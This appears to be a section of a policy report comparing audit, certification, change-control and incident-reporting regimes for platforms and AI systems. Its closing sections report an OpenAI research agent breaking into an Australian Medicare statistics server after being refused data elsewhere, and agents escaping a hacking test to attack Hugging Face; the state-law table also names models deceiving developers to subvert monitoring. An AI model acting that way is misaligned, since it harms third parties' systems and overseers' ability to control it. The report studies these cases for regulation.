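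Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits under the Digital Services Act. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds.

| | First round, late 2024 | Second round, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 84% | 83% |
| Single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
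| Single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

Compact's *From regulation to reality* reports that 18 of the 19 platforms received qualified or adverse opinions in the first round. A handful of failures can make the overall opinion negative, so these opinions look much harsher than the rest of the table and are a poor guide to which platforms are well run. In the second round, several services received a negative opinion although they had failed fewer than one in twenty of their obligations.

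There is also reason for some caution about the improvement in the lower rows, because KPMG sells these audits and its percentages for single obligations appear to exclude obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. An auditor who declines to judge a doubtful area would therefore make the average look better.

In the first round of DSA audits, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok, because the Commission was already investigating the platforms on those points. The public therefore got no independent opinion on the matters that most concerned the regulator. For both platforms, these included the duties to protect children and to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content. The auditors argued that the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first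 DSA Audits*, finds no basis in Article 37 for withholding a conclusion for this reason, and points out that by EY's own account Facebook had cooperated fully. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that auditors fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

The auditors were also reluctant to judge algorithms. In its report on YouTube, EY declined to offer "any form of assurance" on the design, operation and monitoring of the platform's algorithmic systems, and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements in their own reports. EY did compare the public description of YouTube's recommender system, which chooses what users see next, with the system's documents and code. But Holznagel found little sign that EY had formed its own view of the risks the system creates. This is discouraging for anyone who expects the same firms to audit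 frontier models, which are harder to understand than a recommender system.

As in Illinois, auditors often ended up measuring a company against its own standards. The Digital Services Act sets requirements, but many are vague, and EY's contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, ruled out giving opinions on what the law means. For example, the act requires platforms to deal with users' complaints without undue delay, and EY recorded Meta's definition of this as 72 hours. That may well be reasonable, but EY did not say whether it was.

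In the second round, auditors found it much easier to check records than to judge risks. They gave a fully positive opinion to 87 per cent of services on the duty to keep the documents behind a risk assessment, but to only 30 per cent on the duty to reduce the risks. They could not reach a conclusion on risk reduction for a further 17 per cent.

### X changes its auditor

Unlike the accounting firms, FTI Consulting, which audited the social network X in the first round, gave its conclusions even though the Commission had been investigating X since December 2023. It was the only auditor in that round to give negative opinions on the risk duties. FTI found basic gaps in how X had assessed the effects of its recommender system, content moderation and advertising. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but did not produce the assessment.

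X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the Commission might later disagree with them. For the second round, X hired BDO instead, which withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating. KPMG reports that X then received no negative opinions on any single obligation, but that the overall opinion was still negative because of the number of investigations.

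X may have fixed some of the problems. Changing auditors can also be useful, and other EU audit rules require it from time to time so that auditors do not grow too close to their clients. Those rules prevent a company from keeping a lenient auditor indefinitely, but X chose when to change auditors and whom to hire. Albert asks whether the platforms have already captured the system.

The third round was still incomplete when Scott and Jahangir (2026) reviewed it in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* on 1 December. Most companies now compare their child-protection measures with guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, which gives auditors a firmer standard to apply. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. FTI rejected that argument and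 rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. The guidelines may have helped, but FTI had also failed X without them. Pornhub has not changed its policy after either rating.

Generative AI now appears throughout the platforms' own risk assessments. Google added the risk that people form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but treated this mostly as a problem of images made elsewhere. X is itself under investigation over such images from its own chatbot, Grok. An auditor who only confirmed that X had written an assessment and followed its procedures would miss this focus on images made elsewhere.

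### The Gujarat experiment

New York City and the EU both let the audited company choose and pay its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative for two years in Gujarat, where industrial plants had to have environmental audits and normally chose and paid their auditors.

The researchers changed the arrangement in three ways for one group of plants. They assigned auditors at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient one. The auditors' fees came from a central pool, so an auditor would not lose a client by reporting honestly. Other people re-checked the auditors' work, so a false reading might be caught. The remaining plants carried on as before, so the researchers could compare the two groups fairly.

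The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. Under the new arrangement, they reported more truthfully and falsely cleared far fewer plants. Plants audited this way then reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the authorities to act on an honest report. Neither the New York studies nor the European reports contain comparable evidence that an audit reduced the underlying problem.

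The researchers made all three changes together, so the main comparison between the groups cannot show how much each one contributed. A legislature that copied only the cheapest change, such as the central pool, might get a much smaller effect.

### What carries over to AI developers

The finding about who hires the auditor should also apply to AI, because AI auditors have the same conflict of interest. X's change of auditor is only one case, but it shows how easily a company can avoid a critic when it chooses its own auditor. Illinois also lets developers choose theirs. Random assignment would be harder with frontier AI, because there may be only a few competent firms and some will have worked for the developer's rivals. A state could still pick an auditor at random from a short list and let the developer reject a firm only for a stated conflict of interest.

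Re-checking an auditor's work is useful for only part of an AI audit. If two people measure emissions from the same chimney under the same conditions and get very different readings, one of them has probably made a mistake or lied. A second auditor can check some of an AI audit in the same way, by rerunning a test or confirming that a safety committee met when the company said it did. But if two biologists disagree about whether a model would help a novice make a weapon, both may be honest and competent, and a regulator could not fairly punish either of them.

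The larger difference is that auditors in Gujarat had a quantity to measure and a legal limit to compare it with. Auditors in New York City have a quantity, the impact ratio, but no limit. The Digital Services Act provides neither for systemic risks, so most auditors checked documents instead. The Illinois audit is closest to the one under the Digital Services Act, because no instrument measures the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe and the law sets no maximum for it.

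Legislators could set numerical limits for risks that can be measured, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skills. This would give auditors a clearer standard, but it would also create a new incentive to report scores just below the limit. A developer that must add costly safeguards once its model scores 50 per cent would welcome a reported score of 48, much as plant owners in Gujarat welcomed readings just under their limit. Such limits therefore need independent re-checks.

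It will also be hard to tell whether AI audits work. The researchers in Gujarat could go back and measure the pollution, but a year without an AI catastrophe proves very little about the auditors. Evaluations would have to rely on more modest evidence, such as how often an audit uncovers a problem that the company then fixes, and how often a second auditor reaches the same result.

Null compliance should be a smaller problem with frontier developers than with employers. Few companies pass the thresholds for computation and revenue, and Illinois requires those that do to file a statement with the state, so officials should notice if one has no audit. The problem would return if a legislature extended compulsory audits to deployers such as the hospital group, because there are thousands of them and many would decide the law did not apply. Wright and colleagues suggest defining hiring tools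 by their purpose, so that the law covers any software that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result. They also recommend a single public repository for audit reports, which would make missing ones easier to spot.

Someone in government also has to be able to read the reports critically. New York City's department overlooked most of the potential problems in audits that consisted largely of simple ratios. Illinois officials will have far fewer reports to read, but the reports will be much more technical, and developers will have redacted them first.

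## Certificates that expire and changes that require a new one

The audits in Illinois and under the Digital Services Act examine a company every year. The EU AI Act's main check on a high-risk system examines the product, and the developer completes it before the first sale. Whether anyone repeats the check depends on whether the approval expires and whether the system changes enough for the law to treat it as new.

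### How a conformity assessment works

The conformity assessment is where a developer shows that a high-risk system meets the requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Under Article 43 of the amended AI Act, developers assess their own systems, with no outside body involved, for most of the sensitive uses in Annex III, including recruitment, education and critical infrastructure (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

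The software firm behind the job-screening agent would first check that its quality management system, the written procedures by which it designs, tests and corrects its products, meets the act's rules. It would then check the technical documentation, such as the results of its tests on nursing applications, against each requirement. Next it would confirm that the agent's design and the plan for monitoring it after sale match the documentation. Finally it would sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark that goes on products meeting EU rules, and enter the agent in an EU database. Nobody outside the firm has to read the documentation before the hospital group switches the agent on, though a national authority can ask for it later.

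The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces. A developer that has fully applied the EU's official technical standards may assess its own system. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, a testing or certification organisation that a national authority has designated for this work. Most developers of biometric systems would currently have to use a notified body, because only one of the standards for high-risk AI had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and issues a certificate if it is satisfied. For systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public supervisory authority carries out the assessment instead.

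AI inside a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through the procedure in that product's law, which often involves a notified body. The 2026 amendments added that a manufacturer does not have to bring in an outside assessor merely because the product contains high-risk AI. Jacobs, Kuch and Deu, in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, criticise this reliance on product laws because the resulting classification takes too little account of risks specific to AI.

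### Which approvals run out

A notified body's certificate lasts at most four years if the system is in Annex III and five years if it is a regulated product or part of one. The developer can extend it for further periods of the same length, but only after a re-assessment. The notified body can withdraw it early if the system stops meeting the requirements.

A developer that assesses its own system receives no certificate that could expire. This applies to recruitment, education, critical infrastructure and every other use in Annex III except biometrics, and to biometric systems whose developers were able to choose self-assessment. General-purpose models and the many systems outside the high-risk class do not receive certificates either. Recruitment tools in service before 2 December 2027 generally fall outside the high-risk requirements until someone significantly changes their design.

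The expiring certificate therefore covers only a small part of the AI the act regulates. The job-screening agent could still be running in 2040 on the declaration the firm signed in January 2028, as long as nobody makes a change that counts as substantial. Even where certificates expire, four years is a long time for a system whose model changes every few months.

Article 43 allows the European Commission, without a new act of parliament, to move the other Annex III uses from self-assessment to assessment by notified bodies. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies for the work.

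### What counts as a substantial modification

Without an end date, only a substantial modification can force a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change, made after the system has gone on sale or into service, that the developer did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter the purpose for which the developer assessed it. The system then needs a new conformity assessment, even if only its current user will keep using it.

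*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, cites the Commission's general guide on product rules, under which a manufacturer doing a new assessment need not repeat tests on anything the modification does not affect. A firm that replaced its language model would have to repeat most of its tests, but one that changed only the staff training for human oversight would not.

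The assessment procedure determines who decides whether a change is substantial. A developer with a certificate must tell its notified body about any planned change that could affect the system's compliance or purpose. The notified body then decides whether the change requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. A developer that assessed itself decides for itself whether a change is substantial, and must pay for the new assessment if it is. The Commission is preparing guidelines, and CERRE suggests that they list changes that do and do not count as substantial, as existing EU guidance on medical software does.

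For systems that keep learning in use, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the developer determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. This exemption is sensible because a developer that knows it will retrain a model every month can test the retraining process once and record its limits, and would gain little from a full assessment each time.

But the act does not specify how detailed the description must be, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out. A firm could write that it will "adopt improved language models as they become available" and later argue that it had foreseen every replacement. CERRE reads the act more narrowly, as requiring changes to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. It also recognises that developers can choose strategically how broadly to define that assessment. When developers assess their own systems, no outsider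 reviews that choice before the system goes on sale.

### The job-screening agent's first year

In April, the AI company replaced the language model inside the agent. CERRE discusses almost the same case, in which a vendor puts a newer general-purpose model into a recruitment tool and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. If the January documents do not cover such a replacement, and the new model's rankings affect compliance, the software firm needs a new assessment. The firm can only find out whether the rankings affect compliance by testing the new model, and the AI company chose the date of the replacement. The act leaves largely open how companies in the supply chain should notify each other of changes, so the firm would be wise to put a notice period in its contract.

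In June, the firm fine-tuned the agent on the hospital group's past hiring decisions. These are a new kind of data, and if the agent now treats older applicants differently, the change probably counts as substantial. Retraining on recent applications of the same kind as before is closer to maintenance, although it too can shift results between groups of applicants. The hospital group could also change who gets interviews without changing the code or the training data, by using the agent's settings to adjust the scoring weights or lower the cut-off for the short list.

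The web search and memory that the firm added in July are the clearest case. CERRE's examples of changes that can affect compliance include new functions that let a system use external tools and operate more autonomously. Unless the firm planned and assessed these functions in January, it should reassess the agent before releasing them.

The hospital group then began to use the agent to recruit managers. If the firm's instructions limit the agent to nursing posts, this is a new purpose, but it is still recruitment, and CERRE considers the law ambiguous when a purpose expands within one listed use. Using the agent to choose existing staff for promotion would be easier to classify, because CERRE treats that as a distinct high-risk use. In that case, the hospital group could become the "provider" in law and be responsible for the new assessment. The software firm would have to help by providing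 information and technical access, but CERRE finds no direct duty on the hospital group to tell the firm about the change.

None of these rules applies when applicants start writing their CVs with AI, because the definition requires a change to the system and the system hasn't changed. The agent could become almost useless at picking good nurses without triggering a new assessment. The firm still has to monitor the agent's performance and correct problems, but it can only correct the ones it notices.

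An update to one AI system can also make another less reliable. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's developer follows an approved plan to recalibrate it on newer patients, which makes it more accurate. The alarm system hasn't changed, but it now receives scores on a different scale from the ones its developer tested, so it may miss patients who are deteriorating.

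### Approving changes in advance: the FDA's plans

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has worked out how to handle planned changes in more detail than the EU. It judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A significant change normally requires a new submission. Since a 2022 change in the law, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its submission. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new submission.

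The agency's guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it reissued in August 2025, divides a plan into three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. It also states how often the manufacturer expects to update the device, whether people or software will apply the updates, and whether every device will change in the same way.
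- The modification protocol sets out, for each change, what data the manufacturer will use, how it will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass, and how users will learn of the update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests in the protocol deal with those risks.

Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, has gone through an update of this kind, under conditions described in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for correctly clearing people without it. No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the test set. The developers also compared the two versions' results for subgroups of patients to confirm that the update had not made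 the software worse for any of them.

A plan cannot change what a device is for. The FDA also thinks most changes to the "indications for use" (the condition and patients a device is meant for) are too hard to judge in advance. It wants a plan to contain a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning or for replacing the model at will. The FDA will consider updates that software applies by itself, but it suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for them.

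If a new version fails one of its tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Departing from a plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can then seize devices or seek a court order. Changing the plan usually requires a new submission, so a manufacturer can't lower a pass mark after seeing the results.

Few manufacturers have used predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent. They attribute the low uptake to unidentified barriers other than inexperience, since companies with little experience had obtained plans as well as those with a lot. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that public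 documents covered all the main elements for only 72 per cent of the plans.

Use of predetermined change control plans is growing in radiology, the field with the most AI devices. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted 34 radiology AI devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of which the FDA had cleared in 2025. The public summaries did not mention continuous monitoring, or any level of deterioration at which the manufacturer would have to retrain the model. Confidential documents may set such levels, but a hospital could not learn from the summary when its scanner software was due for correction. The FDA's database of harmful events will not show gradual deterioration either, because it is not a reportable event, as *AEGIS* explains.

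The FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI by June 2026, so these plans have no track record with the kind of language model inside the job-screening agent. It would also be harder to write a plan for the agent, because the software firm does not know what the next model will be like. The plan could specify tests instead of changes. Suppose the firm kept 5,000 old applications and promised to run each new model on them before release. It might limit how far the selection rate for any group could fall, and add plainly written CVs from strong candidates to check whether the model favours fluent prose. If the new model failed, the firm would keep the old one. This would not meet the FDA's preference for specific changes, but it would protect applicants far better than a general promise to adopt improved models.

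### How small changes added up on the Boeing 737 MAX

Testing each change separately can still miss the combined effect of several changes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967. Over the next fifty years, it approved a series of new versions by amending the original certificate. Under this procedure, the manufacturer focuses on showing that the parts it has changed, and whatever they affect, are safe.

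Boeing gave the 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in March 2017, larger engines and mounted them further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. At first, MCAS could move the tail stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees at a time, and it acted only when two different kinds of measurement indicated that it should. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, let it move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, and made it depend on a single sensor. Key FAA officials did not know the full extent of the change. Boeing had also persuaded the agency to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

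Faulty sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Later in 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, found that Boeing's certification documents did not include an evaluation of MCAS as a complete and integrated function. It recommended that regulators judge every change in the context of the whole aircraft.

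Boeing had a financial reason to present the MAX as a modest update. It had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million on each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training, according to the House transport committee's final report in 2020. AI developers have a weaker form of the same incentive, because calling a change minor lets them avoid a new assessment.

The job-screening agent went through a similar series of changes. The firm might reasonably judge that the new model, the fine-tuning and the memory were each too small to count. By July, though, the agent searches for applicants' personal lives online and remembers them for years, which makes it very different from the tool the firm tested in January. Comparing it with the June version would reveal only the latest change, so the firm should compare each new version with the one it originally assessed.

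The FDA's rules include a safeguard of this kind. Manufacturers bring most AI devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an older device. If the older device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare its new device with the version the FDA authorised before those changes. The changed version can be used for comparison only after the FDA clears it in a new submission.

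### Ten-yearly reviews of nuclear plants

EU law deals with accumulated change at nuclear plants by requiring operators to reassess each plant's safety at least every ten years, the interval the International Atomic Energy Agency also recommends. The agency's guide covers fourteen topics, including ageing equipment, hazards such as floods, experience from other plants, and the organisation of the staff. Operators have to compare the plant with both current standards and those that applied when it was built, and identify reasonable improvements.

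The review happens whether or not anyone admits that a change was substantial. It also covers things that the EU AI Act's definition leaves out, such as new knowledge about an old hazard. For the job-screening agent, a comparable review would check whether polished writing is still useful for judging a nurse, and whether researchers had found new kinds of bias since January.

A scheduled review can still be inadequate. Japan had periodic reviews before 2011, when a tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 report on the accident found that Japan's rules on periodic reviews and the re-evaluation of hazards had fallen short of international practice. Within months of the accident, EU governments put their plants through special "stress tests" rather than wait for their own ten-yearly reviews. The United States instead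 licenses reactors for up to forty years, can renew the licences for twenty years at a time, and relies on continuous inspection in between.

A ten-year interval suits a reactor, whose basic design hardly changes, but is far too long for the job-screening agent. The scope of the nuclear review is more useful for AI than its timetable.

### Proposals for certifying AI over time

CERRE has suggested something similar for the EU. It thinks routine updates should generally stay outside the substantial modification rules, so that developers are not afraid to improve their systems. As a safeguard, it suggests that the Commission could require a periodic check on whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. CERRE adds that regulators should weigh this against the extra work for developers. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support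 or input to the series in which the paper appeared, so its concern about the burden is not surprising. But a developer that kept its original tests could rerun them without much extra work, and the check would close the gap that the 737 MAX exposed.

Another proposal is to build up independent certification, so that fewer developers judge their own work. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the work of an international group of experts, defines certification as a process in which an independent body attests that an organisation, its staff, its systems or its products meet stated objective standards. The group thought that much of what certification requires was already in place, including experienced certifiers of complex software. But it found that too few people in government understand both AI and certification, and that there is little customer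 demand for certification, without which certifiers will not invest. It suggested that governments and other large buyers create demand through their purchasing.

Two of the group's concerns apply especially to the job-screening agent. First, draft standards dealt mostly with how a company makes decisions and left open what it should try to achieve, which the group thought elected governments should decide. Second, people had not agreed on who is responsible for what when several companies supply parts of one system. A certifier would need to know whether to ask the software firm or the AI company for evidence that the language model treats older applicants fairly. The group wanted suppliers to pass documents along the supply chain so that certifiers could get such evidence.

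Certifying companies instead of products would avoid repeated assessments, but it gives weaker assurance. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that in April 2026 the FDA refused a petition from the company Harrison.ai to exempt certain radiology software from review. The agency argued that a manufacturer with one cleared device may not have the skills to develop the next one safely, and suggested that manufacturers use change control plans instead.

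### How often to review

Any periodic check needs an interval, and a simple calculation gives a starting point. Suppose a review costs c and takes place every T years. Reviews then cost c/T a year. Faults arise at random at a rate of r a year, and each does harm at a rate of h a year until a review finds it. On average a fault arises halfway between two reviews, so it lasts for T/2 and does harm worth h·T/2. With r faults a year, the harm comes to r·h·T/2 a year, and the total yearly cost is:

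c/T + r·h·T/2

Frequent reviews make the first term large, and infrequent reviews make the second term large. To find the lowest total, set the derivative with respect to T, which is −c/T² + r·h/2, equal to zero. This gives:

T = √(2c/(r·h))

If a review costs $2 million, four faults arise each year, and each does $12 million of harm a year, then T = √(4/48) ≈ 0.29 years, or about three and a half months. The table compares this with other intervals, in millions of dollars a year.

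| Interval | Cost of reviews | Harm from faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 24 | 2 | 26 |
| Three and a half months | 6.9 | 6.9 | 13.9 |
| One year | 2 | 24 | 26 |
| Four years | 0.5 | 96 | 96.5 |

With these figures, reviewing yearly costs society nearly twice as much as reviewing at the best interval, and a four-year certificate costs about seven times as much. Doubling or halving the best interval raises the total cost by only a quarter, so small errors matter little. Cheaper reviews should be more frequent. If automated tests cut the price of a review to $20,000, the best interval would be about ten days.

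The formula also helps explain why developers should not choose the interval alone. A developer pays for the whole review but may suffer only part of the harm, because rejected applicants bear the rest. If the developer's share of the harm is $1 million a year for each fault, its cheapest interval is one year.

The calculation assumes that a review finds every fault and that the developer fixes it at once. If each review finds only half of the faults, the best interval falls to two months and the total cost rises to $24 million a year. If reviewers do not know how to detect a certain kind of fault, reviewing more often does not help. Nobody had tested whether the agent could infer illness from gaps in employment, so even monthly reviews with the same tests would have missed that fault.

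It also assumes that faults arise evenly through the year and that only reviews find them. Many faults will come from updates. If the agent has four updates a year and each introduces one fault, a review straight after each update costs $8 million a year, less than any fixed interval in the table, and leaves almost no time for harm. Drift doesn't start with an update, so a developer also needs reviews on fixed dates.

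The formula is least reliable for rare catastrophes. It assumes that harm builds up steadily until a review stops it, but a catastrophe may do all its damage in one day. An economist could replace h with an expected loss. Suppose an undetected fault has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is then $1 billion a year, and with the other figures unchanged, the best interval between reviews is about twelve days. If the chance is one in 100,000, the interval is nearly four months. Nobody has the data to choose between those two probabilities, and the expected loss doesn't reflect the fact that no later review can undo the damage. For such risks, developers need to test more before release and have a way to stop the system quickly.

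## Scheduled self-reviews and incident reports

An auditor will examine each large frontier developer in Illinois once a year, and an outsider might never examine the job-screening agent. Outside such audits, regulators depend on what companies learn about their own systems and report. Some of these duties apply on a schedule, and others apply when something goes wrong.

### Yearly reviews of the safety framework

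All three state laws require a large frontier developer to review its safety framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". A review can therefore end without any change, and the developer does not have to publish its conclusions. In Illinois, the yearly audit will check whether the review took place, but California and New York have no such check. Otherwise, outsiders learn something only when the developer makes a material change to the framework, since it must then publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

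The justification doesn't have to be good. Suppose the AI company has promised not to release any model that can break into computer networks unaided, and a rival releases such a model. The company could drop its promise, release its own model the same day, and four weeks later cite the rival's release as its justification.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter on paper. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic are among the signatories. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes once training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Signatories must assess their frameworks every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason, such as a serious incident or near miss, to think a framework no longer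 works. The assessment must cover whether the framework is adequate and whether the company followed it, including any lapses and the reasons for them. The company must also give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of each new version of its framework within five business days.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

Developers often use a model themselves before they release it. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from this internal use. A developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same requirement, but a developer needs the state's agreement to use a different schedule. Illinois also sets three months as the default.

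These summaries are confidential, and all three states exempt them from public records laws, so a developer can be frank about weaknesses that an attacker could use. But officials receive a developer's short account of its own analysis, and the statutes set no minimum content. The statutes also don't specify what a developer should send if it made no assessment that quarter, although its framework must explain how it assesses such risks.

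### Monitoring a high-risk system after sale

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system, such as the job-screening agent, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life and to check that the system still meets the act's requirements. The developer sets out how it will do this in a post-market monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation.

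The software firm's plan might cover complaints, the share of each group that reaches the short list, and how often recruiters overrule the ranking. The hospital group holds most of this information. Under Article 72, developers are expected to use data from deployers, and the act also requires deployers to monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Even so, the firm would be wise to secure access in its contract. Where relevant, the firm must also study how its system interacts with other AI systems. That could catch problems like the one in CERRE's hospital example, where an update to one system made another less reliable.

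Monitoring works only for things that someone records. Applicants don't usually state their medical history, so no weekly chart would have shown that the agent was marking people down for gaps caused by illness. The firm would have needed to test the agent on pairs of CVs that were identical except for the gap.

The firm does not have to send its monitoring results to anyone routinely. If it finds that the agent no longer meets the requirements, it must correct the fault, and it must inform the authorities if the agent presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. An authority can ask for the documents at any time, but something has to prompt it to ask.

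### What counts as a reportable incident

The three state laws define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

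The first category means that if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, these laws would not require the developer to report the theft until it led to an injury.

| | AI Act, Article 73 | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | A high-risk system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | The four categories above | Same | Same |
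| Who reports | The system's developer; deployers must alert the developer and the authorities | Frontier developers; the public may also report | Same | Same |
| To whom | The national market surveillance authority where the incident happened | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| How fast | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after deciding that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe so |
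| If death or serious injury is imminent | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
| What becomes public | No routine publication | A yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | The same from 2028 | The same from 2029 |

Article 73 covers more kinds of harm and is the only one of these rules that could apply to the rejected nurses. If the agent's treatment of people who had been ill broke discrimination law, the software firm would have to report it. The firm would then have to investigate, and it would have to tell the authorities before altering the agent in a way that might hide the cause. That requirement does not bind the AI company in the same way, so the company might retire the model that did the ranking before investigators arrived.

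New York and Illinois can fine only large developers for failing to report an incident, so a start-up that trained a frontier model would have to report incidents but would face no fine if it didn't.

### The Medicare portal breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records or other personal information.

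OpenAI was using this agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 29 days later. It used an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw the message almost 36 hours after it was sent. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email, so some of the delay was the government's own. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

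The state laws would almost certainly not have required a report even if the portal had been in those states. Nobody took OpenAI's weights and nobody was hurt, which rules out the first and third categories. The second can include an unsupervised cyberattack, but only one that causes catastrophic harm, and this breach fell far short of that. The fourth requires deception of the developer. The published account describes an agent that broke into someone else's server, but it is unclear whether the agent also hid this from OpenAI. For California, the scenario is barely hypothetical, since SB 53 was already in force and OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco.

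Article 73 would not have applied either, because it covers high-risk systems on the EU market and this was a company's internal agent doing research. The closest rule is in the EU code of practice, which gives signatories five days to tell the AI Office about a model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack. OpenAI could have argued that the breach was not serious, or that the code did not cover a model it had not put on the market.

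A broader definition would have helped only with the second part of the delay. If the breach had counted, and OpenAI learned of it on 12 August, the 72-hour deadline would have expired on 15 August and California's 15-day deadline on 27 August, both well before 10 September. None of the deadlines affects the first 54 days, because each starts only when the developer knows or should suspect that something has happened.

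The report would also have gone to a state office. The state laws do not require developers to tell the victim. Data-breach laws usually require the organisation that holds the data to give notice, but in this case that organisation did not know it had been hacked.

### What OpenAI has chosen to publish

OpenAI has disclosed a good deal that these laws did not require. By 16 October 2026 it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). It also issued a technical report on the most serious one, in which its models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given a set of hacking problems to an internal prototype and to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has since released (Fortune, 2026). Other developers running similar tests can use its finding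 that agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time and computation to spend on a task that might be impossible.

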